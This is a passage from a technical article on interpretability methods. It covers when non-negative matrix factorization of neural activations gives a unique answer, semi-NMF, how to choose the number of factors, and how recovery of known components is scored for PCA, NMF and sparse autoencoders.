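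The updates are gradient descent with an unusual step size. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to D is AᵀAD − AᵀX, and subtracting it with a separate step size of D/(AᵀAD) for each entry gives the first update. These steps are not small, so they could overshoot and increase the error, but Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises. They constructed a bowl-shaped function that equals the error at the current point and is at least as large as the error everywhere else. The update moves to this function's minimum. The error there is at most the function's minimum value, which is at most the error before the update.

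This does not guarantee the best possible fit. The error is convex in A when D is fixed, and in D when A is fixed, but not in both together, so different starting values can lead to different solutions. Lee and Seung wrote that the updates reach at least a local minimum. *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics* (2025) points out that this is slightly too strong, because the error can fall steadily and level off without reaching a local minimum. For example, an entry that is exactly zero stays at zero, even if increasing it would improve the fit.

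### Why non-negativity suits activations after a ReLU

A ReLU layer has no negative outputs, so NMF can factor its activation matrix directly, although convolutional activations need some reshaping first. A zero in the matrix means that the neuron is off.

The larger attraction of NMF is that its parts can only add. PCA, as Lee and Seung put it, uses cancellations. It rebuilds the sample (2,1) by taking the average activation (1.5,1.5), adding 0.5 to the first neuron and subtracting 0.5 from the second. To understand the second component, an analyst has to keep in mind what it is subtracted from. In an exact NMF nothing is subtracted, so a factor can't contribute more to a neuron than that neuron's activation, and it can be present in a sample only if every neuron it uses is on.

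In the best-known example, Lee and Seung (1999) reported that NMF splits photographs of faces into parts such as noses, eyes and ears. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, repeated this with 13,232 photographs and 49 factors and also got recognisable pieces of faces. But no list of the true parts of a face exists, so these results show only that the factors look sensible. For the reasons given earlier, that is weak evidence that NMF found the true parts.

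NMF also depends on the neuron axes in a way that PCA does not. In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) simulated data from sparse components and ran both methods before and after rotating the data. PCA returned the same components once they had corrected for the rotation, but NMF returned different ones. This is a reason to use NMF if the neuron axes matter in the network, as they plausibly do after a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately.

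ReLU outputs can still violate the model that NMF assumes, because a component may work by suppressing neurons, which NMF cannot represent. Suppose two components push a pair of neurons by (2,−1) and (1,2) before the ReLU. After the ReLU, they give (2,0) and (1,2) when each is present alone, but together they give (3,1) rather than their sum, (3,2). NMF with the directions (2,0) and (1,2) can fit all three samples perfectly, but it gives the second component a coefficient of 0.5 in the last sample, even though that component is fully present.

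### A cone between the data and the axes

Donoho and Stodden described the problem geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003). All the non-negative combinations of k directions form a cone with its tip at the origin. In an exact NMF, this cone contains every sample. It also lies inside the non-negative region, where every neuron's activation is zero or more, because the directions have no negative entries. Finding an exact NMF therefore means finding a cone with k edges that meets both conditions, and the answer is unique if only one such cone exists.

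With two neurons, a cone is just a wedge. The samples in the running example fill the wedge between (2,1) and (1,2), which runs from about 27 to 63 degrees above the first axis. The non-negative region runs from 0 to 90 degrees. Any wedge that starts between 0 and 27 degrees and ends between 63 and 90 fits the data exactly. Three of them are:

| Directions | Cosine with the true directions | Coefficients when only d1 is present |
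|---|---|---|
| (2,1) and (1,2) | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (3,1) and (1,3) | 0.990 | 0.625 and 0.125 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 0.894 | 2 and 1 |

Unlike PCA, which had one wrong answer for this dataset, NMF has a continuous range of answers, with the true pair at one extreme and the bare neurons at the other. All of them have zero error, so the objective doesn't favor any of them.

Donoho and Stodden showed that this problem affects any dataset whose entries are all strictly positive. Such data lie away from the boundary of the non-negative region, so the edges of the cone can tilt slightly inwards from the axes and still enclose every sample. A unique factorization therefore requires some zeros in the data. Adding a constant to signed activations to make them non-negative for NMF can prevent uniqueness, because the shift can leave few zeros or none.

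### Two extra neurons make the answer unique

The next example adds two neurons to the network, so that d1 = (2,1,1,0) and d2 = (1,2,0,1). The third neuron responds only to d1 and the fourth only to d2. The samples are (0,0,0,0), (2,1,1,0), (1,2,0,1) and (3,3,1,1).

At rank 2, NMF now has only one exact answer. The samples lie in a plane, and two directions that reproduce them exactly must lie in the same plane. Each factor therefore has the form

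f = a·d1 + b·d2

The third entry of f is a and the fourth is b. Neither can be negative, so every factor is a non-negative mixture of d1 and d2. The sample with d1 alone must also be a non-negative combination of the factors. If both factors contained some d2, any combination of them would too. So one factor must be a scaled copy of d1, and by the same argument the other must be a scaled copy of d2.

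The proof rules out a wider cone because it would need a negative weight on a private neuron. It also rules out a narrower cone, which would leave out a sample in which a component appears alone. If the only samples were instead the mixtures 2d1 + d2 = (5,4,2,1) and d1 + 2d2 = (4,5,1,2), those mixtures could serve as the factors and would fit perfectly.

The extra neurons don't help PCA. Its directions are now (3,3,1,1) and (1,−1,1,−1), which are still the sum and difference of the true directions.

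### General conditions

The coefficient matrix is separable if every component appears alone in at least one sample, and D is separable if every component has a neuron that no other component uses. In the four-neuron example, both matrices are separable.

Separable coefficients make the problem much easier because the true directions are already among the rows of X, so we only need to find which ones. Fu and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, called the successive projection algorithm. It divides each sample by its sum, picks the longest vector, removes that direction from all the samples, and repeats until it has picked k samples. The first pick must be a pure sample because a weighted average of several vectors can't be longer than the longest of them. In the four-neuron example, the scaled versions of d1 and d2 each have a squared length of 0.375, while the mixture has a squared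 length of 0.3125. The algorithm tolerates modest noise, but an early mistake affects the later picks.

Donoho and Stodden proved uniqueness for a family of images in which several parts each take one of several positions, every position has its own pixel, and the dataset contains every combination. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) notes that the theorem as printed omits the condition that each part needs more than two positions. For example, if two limbs have two positions each and each position lights one pixel, there are four images with two lit pixels each. Either the four single pixels or the four images themselves can serve as components that reproduce the dataset exactly, so the factorization is not unique.

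*On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls separability stringent and credits Huang and colleagues with a much weaker replacement. Their condition, called sufficiently scattered, requires the samples' coefficients to spread out widely without necessarily reaching the axes. To define it, plot each sample as a point in a k-dimensional space whose axes are its k coefficients. Inside the non-negative region of this space, draw the round cone that just touches every wall. It consists of the vectors x with

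x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k−1)·‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The coefficients are sufficiently scattered if their own cone contains the round one, apart from a technical clause that excludes borderline cases. For k = 3, the round cone extends about 35 degrees from its central axis, while the coordinate axes are about 55 degrees away, so there is room to spare. For k = 2 it fills the whole quadrant, and the condition is no weaker than separability.

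In a lemma, Donoho and Stodden showed that the only cone with p edges that contains the round cone and lies inside the non-negative region in p dimensions is the non-negative region itself. The proof uses the dual of a cone, which is the set of directions at most 90 degrees from everything in the cone, so a wider cone has a narrower dual. The non-negative region is its own dual. The dual of the round cone is a larger round cone whose surface passes through all the coordinate axes. Any cone with p edges that fits between the round cone and the non-negative region has a dual that also has p edges, contains every axis, and lies inside the larger round cone. No direction on the surface of a round cone is a mixture of other directions in that cone, so every axis must be an edge of the dual. There are p axes and only p edges, so the dual is the non-negative region, and therefore the original cone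 is too.

Huang and colleagues proved in 2014 that NMF is unique, up to order and scale, if both the coefficients and the directions are sufficiently scattered. For the directions, the scattered points are the columns of D, one per neuron. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) adds that the theorem covers exact factorisations in which k equals the rank of X. Fu and colleagues sketch the reason for uniqueness. Any other factorisation has the form AM and M⁻¹D for some matrix M. If M widens or rotates the cloud of coefficients, some coefficients become negative. If M narrows it, M⁻¹ widens the cloud of directions, and some of its points become negative. M can therefore only reorder and rescale the components. Unlike the conditions for PCA, this theorem does not require perpendicular directions or uncorrelated coefficients.

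### Choosing the smallest cone

Minimum-volume NMF is a remedy when the directions have too few zeros. It chooses the smallest cone that contains the data. Fu and colleagues trace the idea to a 1994 conjecture by Craig about satellite images, in which a material's spectrum often has no zeros.

In the two-neuron example, the smallest wedge around the data is the one between d1 and d2. Comparing areas requires a fixed scale, for instance making each column of A sum to 3. The true pair then spans a parallelogram of area 3, the directions along (3,1) and (1,3) span 4.5, and those along the neurons span 9. Minimising the area therefore selects the true pair, which ordinary NMF could not distinguish from the others.

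Fu and colleagues report a proof that this works whenever the coefficients are sufficiently scattered and the k directions are linearly independent. The directions need not contain zeros, and they can have negative entries. The proof assumes that the factorization fits the data exactly. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) studies noisy data under a stricter version of the scattering condition, which requires the coefficients to cover a somewhat wider round cone.

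Fu and colleagues also illustrate how such guarantees can help in practice by comparing two ways of finding five topics in 1,683 news articles. A classic topic model with no known guarantee of uniqueness spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. A method designed to be identifiable found five topics that each covered a single story, including a strike at General Motors and the 1997 basketball finals. The difference is easy to see, though this is only one dataset, judged by reading lists of keywords.

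### Do activations meet the conditions?

We can't check the conditions directly because they concern the true A and D, which we don't know, but tests on random matrices are somewhat encouraging. Fu and colleagues generated coefficients for 500 samples, set a share of them to zero at random, and tested whether the result was sufficiently scattered. They report that with k components, k−1 zeros per component are enough with very high probability. With 20 components, each would have to be absent from only 19 samples, and most components of a real network are probably absent far more often.

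But absences in a real network are not random, and some patterns of absence make uniqueness impossible. Suppose the first component never appears without the second, as a component for "pinned knight" would never appear without one for "knight". Let c be the smallest ratio of a2 to a1 in the samples where the first component appears. Then

a1·d1 + a2·d2 = a1·(d1 + c·d2) + (a2 − c·a1)·d2

and nothing on the right is negative. The mixture d1 + c·d2 can replace d1 with no loss of fit. So a hierarchy of concepts, which is common in chess and everywhere in language, leaves the more specific component mixed with the more general one by an amount that the data can't determine.

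A similar argument applies to the neurons. If d2 uses every neuron that d1 uses, then subtracting a little of d1 from d2 leaves no negative weights, and the coefficients can change to compensate. This happens in the two-neuron example, where d2 − ½·d1 = (0, 1.5), which uses only the second neuron. In a layer with thousands of neurons, one component's neurons are unlikely to include all of another's if each component uses a modest share of them, but this will often happen if most components use most neurons. The size of the possible error depends on the smallest ratio of d2's weight to d1's across the neurons d1 uses. If d2 barely uses one of those neurons, the possible error is small even though the answer is not strictly unique.

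Components that are always present cause the same problem. Donoho and Stodden tested Lee and Seung's code on Swimmer, a set of 256 drawings of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each with four possible positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. Every image contains four limbs, so adding a quarter of the torso to each limb position still reconstructs every image perfectly. Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, repeated the test and found that the torso is divided differently among the limb positions depending on the random start. Many neurons have a baseline activation that hardly varies between inputs. PCA removes this baseline by centring, but NMF has to represent it in the factors, so faint copies of it may well appear in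 otherwise good ones.

NMF of real activations will probably recover some components and leave others partly mixed. It is most likely to separate components that appear independently of the rest and have some neurons that no other component uses. An analyst can check the returned factors for ambiguity. If one factor never appears without another, or uses only neurons that another factor also uses, then by the algebra above the data do not uniquely determine that pair.

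### Choosing the number of factors

The theorems assume that the analyst knows k, the number of components. In PCA a poor choice of k does little harm, because going from 10 components to 11 leaves the first 10 unchanged. NMF factors are not nested in this way, as *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) explains, so a larger k can change all of them.

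In the four-neuron example, k = 1 gives a factor along (3,3,1,1). Its coefficient is 0.5 when either component appears alone and 1 when both do, so it shows how many components are present but doesn't distinguish d1 from d2. This factor still explains 83% of the variance. The fit is already perfect at k = 2, so k = 3 can't improve it, but a third factor allows many new ways to achieve the same fit. NMF could split d1 into (2,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,0), two pieces that always occur together. It could also keep d1 and d2 and add a third factor for their combination, (3,3,1,1). An analyst might give each of these factors a convincing name.

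The simplest way to choose k is to plot the reconstruction error. The lowest achievable error never rises with k, so people look for the point where it stops falling quickly. On the clean Swimmer images, Khalafyan and colleagues saw a sudden drop at 16 to 18 factors, which is about right, but weak noise made the drop unreliable. They treat 17 as the smallest number that fits exactly, counting the torso as a separate part. Sharing the torso among the limbs reduces the number to 16, and *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column ℓ2,0 Regularization* (2026) also uses 16 as its reference value. So the number of components depends on what researchers count as a component, even in a dataset they drew themselves.

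Holding out data gives a firmer test. One way is to leave out whole samples, learn D from the rest, and then fit coefficients to the samples left out. However, each extra direction gives those coefficients more freedom, so the error tends to keep falling. In the library study of 92 events, the held-out error fell by 41.9% from two factors to three and by another 13.3% from three to four. The study used three factors because the large gain came at three and the factors were still very stable.

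Hiding individual entries avoids the problem. The analyst marks random entries of X as missing, fits A and D to the visible ones, and uses AD to predict the hidden ones. A real component improves the predictions because the analyst can detect it from the visible neurons and use its direction to predict the hidden ones. A factor that fits noise makes the predictions worse. *Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables* (2026) notes that this kind of test penalises too large a rank and gives a clear minimum in prediction error. *Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features* (2025), a medical imaging study, hid 20% of the entries, averaged the results over 10 random selections, and combined the average with a measure of stability.

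*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that the approach finds the right number of dimensions. Its method factorises a table of similarities between inputs rather than the activations themselves, and picks the rank with the lowest error on held-out similarities. In simulations with a known number of dimensions, this was more accurate than two standard methods based on eigenvalues. The method recovered the dimensions themselves well when each input involved only a few of them, and less well when they were more diffuse and overlapping, as the uniqueness conditions would suggest.

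Choosing k may be harder for activations than for these simulations. The error in predicting hidden entries has a minimum because noise in the visible entries does not predict noise in the hidden ones. In a network, most of what a small factorisation leaves out is real activity shared between many neurons, so extra factors may keep improving the predictions, and the k that predicts best could be far larger than the number of components an analyst hoped to interpret.

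### Agreement across random starts

Running NMF several times from different starting points takes little compute, and it tests both uniqueness and the choice of k. The order of the factors is arbitrary, so the analyst pairs up the factors from two runs and then checks how similar the two factors in each pair are.

Published results differ on how often the runs agree. *Geometric estimation of NV charge-state contributions from a low-dimensional spectral representation* (2026) applied NMF with two factors to nine spectra of light from defects in diamond. One run started from random numbers and the other from two of the measured spectra. The two runs produced clearly different factors, but their errors were of the same order (1.32 and 1.11 in the same tiny units). This is close to a worst case, much like the two-neuron example, because there were only nine samples and each was a mixture of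 two broad, overlapping spectra.

*An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compared the factors from different algorithms in over 400 experimental settings and found distinct local minima in only four. In the others, when the errors were comparable, the factors matched after reordering and rescaling, or after a rotation. The rotations make this result much less encouraging for interpretability. Two answers that differ by a rotation fit equally well, but their factors are different directions, and an analyst would describe them differently.

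Mahner and colleagues ran their method 30 times from random starts on each of their real datasets, including human similarity judgements and the activations of a network trained on images and text. Average reliability was above 0.82 for every dataset.

Marvi and colleagues took a similar precaution when they applied a Bayesian version of NMF to brain scans and image networks. They combined 50 runs into a consensus, set k to 20 based on an earlier study, and reported similar results for values of k from 10 to 30.

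Khalafyan and colleagues argue that the factors are stable when k is near a particular value. They estimate this value as the smallest k at which every pixel of every image is relatively brighter in some factor than in the image, and relatively dimmer in some other factor. The estimate is 26 and 30 for two collections of faces, for which the correct k is unknown, and 14 for Swimmer, fewer than its 16 limb positions. They describe the estimate as stable against weak noise, but flipping 5% of the pixels raised it from 30 to 46 for one set of faces, and to 44 or 76 for Swimmer, depending on how many exceptions they allowed.

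Runs can agree on the wrong factors. With k = 1, the four-neuron example gives the merged factor (3,3,1,1) every time. Disagreement is more informative because at least one of the runs must have returned something other than the true components.

### Semi-NMF for signed activations

Many layers have activations of both signs, including the main pathway of a transformer, to which each layer adds its output. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing such activations to make them non-negative may distort their structure, and note that most work on networks uses semi-NMF instead. It minimises the same error,

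‖X − AD‖² with A ≥ 0

but puts no constraint on D. A component can then lower some neurons and raise others, while its coefficient still runs from absent to strongly present. (Results on language models come later.)

The price is uniqueness. The walls of the non-negative region no longer limit the cone, and as Donoho and Stodden point out, every cone has a larger one around it. Even the four-neuron example loses its single answer. The directions

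2d1 − d2 = (3,0,2,−1) and 2d2 − d1 = (0,3,−1,2)

reproduce every sample with non-negative coefficients. The sample with d1 alone, for instance, is two thirds of the first plus one third of the second. The private neurons used to exclude this pair, because it needs negative weights on them, and semi-NMF allows those weights.

Plain semi-NMF is therefore never unique when the fit is exact and k is at least 2, regardless of how much data there is or how cleanly the components are separated. Minimum-volume methods can restore uniqueness, since their guarantee allows directions with entries of either sign. With the columns of A scaled to the same sums, the two directions above span three times the area that d1 and d2 do, so choosing the smallest cone would rule them out. The guarantee still requires sufficiently scattered coefficients, so it does not help with a component that never appears without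 another.

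## How recovery is scored against a ground truth

Even when researchers know the true components, they have to decide what counts as recovering one. In the running example, PCA's result scores anywhere from zero to perfect, depending on the rule.

### Comparing directions

The most common scores compare directions. Let d1, …, dK be the known directions and r1, …, rk the returned ones. The cosine similarity of a pair is

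c(i,j) = |dᵢ·rⱼ| / (‖dᵢ‖·‖rⱼ‖)

The absolute cosine similarity between a recovered component and a true one is 1 when they lie on the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. We take the absolute value because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. For semi-NMF it is better to use the signed cosine, because the coefficients can't be negative, so a direction and its opposite are different components.

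The mean maximum cosine similarity finds the best match for each known direction and averages the results:

MMCS = (1/K) · Σᵢ maxⱼ c(i,j)

The recovery share at a threshold t is the fraction of known directions whose best cosine is at least t. Korznikov and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8. On the version of their synthetic data where every component is equally common, one SAE design explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 known directions.

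In the running example, PCA returns (1,1) and (1,−1). The first has a cosine of 0.949 with each true direction, so the MMCS is 0.949 and the recovery share at a threshold of 0.9 is 2 out of 2. But both true directions match the same principal component, which can't be both variables.

One-to-one matching prevents this by letting each returned direction match at most one known direction. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the score as

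(1/min(K,k)) · max over pairings of Σ c(i,j)

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. For PCA's answer, one true direction gets (1,1) with a cosine of 0.949, and the other has to take (1,−1) with a cosine of 0.316. The mean is 0.632 and the recovery share is 1 out of 2. Which of the two counts as recovered is arbitrary, because both pairings give the same total.

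Of all the pairs of perpendicular directions in this plane, PCA's pair has the highest possible MMCS and the lowest possible one-to-one score.

The two rules sometimes agree closely. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs from different random starts and reports that both rules give nearly the same set of matched components, with an overlap of 0.978. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that the rules differ when a component's closest partner already has a match. This is probably common with PCA, because its first direction tends to fall between several overlapping true directions.

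### Comparing coefficients

For a simulated chip or a chess network, researchers know the value of each variable in each sample but not the direction that carries it. They can still compare a variable's values with a component's coefficients. Replacing c(i,j) in the one-to-one score with the absolute correlation over samples gives the mean correlation coefficient, which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. (Song and colleagues use the same name for the cosine version, so it is worth checking which one a study reports.)

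In the running example, each PCA coefficient has a correlation of 0.707 with each true variable, so at a threshold of 0.9 PCA recovers neither. The cosine of 0.949 made PCA look better because it doesn't measure how the coefficient varies from sample to sample.

Another approach is to predict each known variable from all the returned coefficients together. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

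where z is the variable, z̄ its average and ẑ the prediction of a linear regression. If a1 and a2 are the PCA coefficients, the presence of d1 is exactly

0.5 + 0.236·a1 + 0.707·a2

and reversing the last sign gives the presence of d2. R² is therefore 1 for both variables. With only the first component, it would be 0.5.

A perfect R² means that the components have kept the information, but the axes can still be wrong, because any invertible mixture of the true coefficients also scores 1, as do the raw neurons in this example. When k equals the number of neurons in the layer, regression on PCA coefficients is equivalent to a linear probe on the activations, so a high score is not evidence in favour of PCA.

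Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, combine the regression with a measure of mixing. They take the size of each regression weight, after scaling the coefficients to equal variance, as the importance of a component for a variable. The disentanglement of a component is

1 + Σ p·log p

where the p's are the shares of its importance that go to each of the K variables and the logarithm has base K. A component that helps to predict only one variable scores 1, and a component that helps equally with all of them scores 0. Both principal components in the running example score 0, the worst possible, although together they predict perfectly.

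Eastwood and colleagues also define completeness, which is 1 when each variable depends on only one component. They prove that the components are the true ones, up to order and sign, if there are as many components as variables and disentanglement, completeness and linear prediction are all perfect. If only linear prediction is perfect, the components are guaranteed only to be an invertible linear mixture of the true ones.

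### Comparing subspaces

Scoring the recovery of a subspace requires a measure that doesn't depend on the axes chosen within it, such as principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between such vectors that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the rows of Q and R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of QRᵀ.

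With two neurons, any two independent directions span the whole plane, so the principal angles are zero whatever the method returns. The four-neuron example from the discussion of NMF is more informative. PCA returns the sum and difference of d1 and d2, which span the correct plane in the four-dimensional space, so both principal angles are zero. But neither direction matches a true one. The sum has a cosine of 0.913 with each of d1 and d2, and the difference has an absolute cosine of 0.408 with each.

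Here are the scores for the two-neuron example, alongside those for the bare neurons, which are one of NMF's exact answers:

| Score | PCA | Bare neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | 0.949 | 0.894 |
| Share at 0.9, shared matches allowed | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Mean cosine, one-to-one | 0.632 | 0.894 |
| Share at 0.9, one-to-one | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Mean correlation, one-to-one | 0.707 | 0.894 |
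| R² from all components | 1 | 1 |
| Mean disentanglement | 0 | 0.08 |
| Principal angles | 0° | 0° |

PCA scores better than the neurons when matches can be shared, but the neurons score better on average when each match must be one-to-one. The one-to-one scores are the relevant ones for labeling individual components, preferably for coefficients as well as directions. R² is the better guide if the only question is whether a few components hold enough information for a task.

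### The list of known variables

A recovery share also depends on its denominator. The one-to-one formula divides by min(K,k), the smaller of the two counts, so known components beyond the number of returned ones don't count against the method. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 planted directions, and they recommend testing it with SAEs of 4,096 components. An SAE of that size could get a perfect one-to-one score while missing three quarters of the directions. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the correlation version with artificial representations that copied some of the variables exactly and dropped the rest. The score was 1.0 even when only one variable was left. Dividing by K instead would count the missing components against the method.

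The ground-truth list may contain redundant entries. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage. A method that returned only temperature and current would therefore capture all the information, but its recovery share would be 2 out of 4. A regression score can count a missing variable as recovered if it depends on one other variable, but none of the scores Joshi and colleagues tested did so reliably when the missing variable depended on several. Lists of chess concepts have the same problem, since material balance, for example, can be calculated from the piece counts.

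Another choice is whether to count rare and common components equally. In the version of Korznikov and colleagues' data where frequencies vary, the SAEs that recovered 7 to 9% of the directions found almost exclusively the most common ones. A method that found exactly the most common 8% would score 8% if every component counted equally, but about 55% if each were weighted by how often it appears.

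### Thresholds and chance

A cosine threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 26 degrees, 0.8 allows 37 degrees and 0.7 allows 46 degrees. The true directions in the running example have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, so at a threshold of 0.8, a method that returned only d1 would also get credit for d2. The threshold should therefore be higher than the similarity between the known directions.

NMF's exact solutions to this example range from the true directions to the individual neurons. Depending on the random start, NMF can therefore recover neither or both of the two true directions at a cosine threshold of 0.9. Reporting the share recovered at several thresholds makes this kind of sensitivity visible. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares SAEs from different random starts and reports the share of matched components with a cosine above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, along with the mean and median cosine.

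Some matches happen by chance, especially in low dimensions. In a plane with two perpendicular axes, every direction is within 45 degrees of one of them. If we choose the axes at random, the average MMCS is 0.90, and a given direction passes the 0.9 threshold 57% of the time. PCA's MMCS of 0.949 is not much higher. Under one-to-one matching, random axes average 0.81 in the running example, well above PCA's 0.632.

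Chance matches get weaker as the number of dimensions grows and stronger as the number of candidates grows. The best cosine between a fixed direction and m random ones in d dimensions is roughly √(2 ln m / d), provided d is large compared with ln m. For the 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, this is about 0.4, well below a threshold of 0.8.

In small synthetic tests, even random directions can score well. Song and colleagues planted 16 directions in 8 dimensions, with three present in each sample. A TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE), which limits the number of active components, had a one-to-one score of 0.97, and a standard SAE scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6. The TopK result is still impressive, but the standard SAE may have recovered almost nothing.

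Correlations between coefficients and variables have a different chance level, which depends on the number of samples. Joshi and colleagues scored representations made of pure noise and derived the approximation √(2 ln m / n) for m returned components and n samples. In one of their cases, with half as many components as samples, noise had a mean correlation of 0.83. They warn that the score is unreliable once m exceeds a tenth of n. That rule seems too simple, because their formula depends on more than the ratio of m to n. With 4,096 components, it gives about 0.24 for 300 samples but only 0.06 for 5,000, even though m is still far more than a tenth of n. The 0.83 probably comes from a very small sample. They also recommend reporting the score of a noise baseline next to the real one, which avoids relying on any formula.

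Correlated variables can also inflate the score. Joshi and colleagues prove that the one-to-one correlation of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the variables become perfectly correlated, even though every coefficient still mixes all of them. PCA is partly protected because its coefficients are uncorrelated with each other, so two of them can't both correlate strongly with the same variable. But this only helps if each coefficient can be matched to only one variable. If d1 and d2 in the running example had a correlation of 0.7, the first PCA coefficient would have a correlation of 0.92 with both.

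### Returned components that match nothing

MMCS counts only the best match for each known direction, so returned components that match none of them don't affect it. Adding components can raise the score but never lower it. An analyst could return a thousand random directions along with two good ones without being penalized, but anyone interpreting the components would spend nearly all their time on the random ones.

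The simplest remedy is to report both the recovery share and the fraction of returned components that match a known direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measure uniqueness, which is the number of different known directions that are the best match for at least one returned component, divided by the number of returned components. PCA's uniqueness in the running example depends on how we break the tie for (1,−1), which is equally far from both known directions.

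They also treat each returned component as a detector for its best-matching known component. Precision is the fraction of samples with the detector active in which the known component is really present. Recall is the fraction of samples with the known component present in which the detector is active. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For SAEs, "active" can mean greater than zero. That definition doesn't suit PCA, whose coefficients are centred and can be negative. It also counts too many coefficients as active in NMF with Lee and Seung's updates, which shrink small coefficients without bringing them to zero. If NMF returned the true directions in the running example, the detector for d1 would still have a small positive coefficient in the sample with only d2. Its precision would be 2/3 and its F1 score 0.8, even though its direction was perfect. A small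 positive cut-off solves this, but the analyst has to choose it, ideally on separate samples.

### Directions built from labels

Researchers don't know the true directions in a language model, so they can't score recovery against them, but they can compare runs with each other instead. On their synthetic data, Song and colleagues found that the one-to-one score between two runs followed the score against the truth and ended at a similar value. But runs that agree may still share an error, as with repeated runs of NMF.

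*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) instead used labels to build a dictionary of directions that other methods can be compared with. It studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified the parts of the model that solve this task and three variables those parts depend on: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

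For each value of each variable, they computed a direction. The direction for "the name to be predicted is Mary" is

u(Mary) = average activation when the name is Mary − average activation over all sentences

A sentence's activation is approximately the overall average plus the three directions that apply to the sentence. In the running example, the same method gives the vector for "d1 is present" as (1, 0.5), which points exactly along d1.

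They then checked whether these directions control the model. To change Mary to Alice, for instance, they subtracted u(Mary) from the activation, added u(Alice), and let the model continue. The right result is known, because they could also run the model on a sentence that really contains Alice and copy the activation from there. Edit accuracy is the fraction of edits that lead to the same next word as this copying does. They also trained linear probes to check that each edit changed the intended variable and left the other two alone. (Separately, they tested how well the model works on reconstructed activations.)

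To evaluate an SAE, they allowed a small number of changes to the components of an activation. In the main comparison, they removed one component and added another, using a greedy search to choose the pair that brought the activation as close as possible to the target. The SAE's directions did not have to match their own, since a different set might be just as useful. In a stricter version, they chose the components whose activity best matched the labels by F1 score.

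An SAE could pass this test without separating the variables. If it had one component for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, it could make any edit by swapping the entire activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed and compared that with the amount the label-based edit removed.

Standard SAEs did much worse than the label-based directions. Two newer designs, gated and especially TopK, were competitive with the label-based directions, particularly when the search could use any component. These SAEs were trained on the task's own sentences, and standard SAEs trained on general text did even worse.

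The test needs only directions and coefficients, so it would also work for PCA and NMF. PCA would probably do poorly under the limit on changes. In the running example, replacing d1 with d2 changes only the second PCA coefficient, but adding d2 to a sample that already has d1 changes both. In a layer with hundreds of components, a single edit could involve most of them.

Label-based directions are also only estimates of the ground truth. If d2 appeared in 80% of the samples with d1 but only half of all samples, the recipe would give (1.3, 1.1) for d1, which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true direction. Makelov and colleagues could avoid much of this problem because they designed the sentences, but they acknowledge that they imposed the variables themselves and that the task is highly templated. Finding suitable variables for a new task takes work and may be impossible for open-ended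 text.

### From similar directions to used directions

A high cosine doesn't show that the network uses a direction. Suppose a unit in the next layer of the running example computes neuron 1 minus neuron 2. Its value rises by 1 when d1 appears and falls by 1 when d2 appears. Moving the activation along (1,1), which has a cosine of 0.949 with d1, doesn't change this value because both neurons change by the same amount.

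Correlation and regression have a similar weakness. They show that the activations contain information about a variable, but later layers may ignore it.

A researcher can test directly whether later layers respond to a component by changing its coefficient, running the rest of the network and observing the output. If the output changes as predicted and other behaviour stays the same, this is evidence that they do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs of components from two sparse autoencoders have matching effects on the output, as well as how many have high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, an image network, the share of pairs with matching effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

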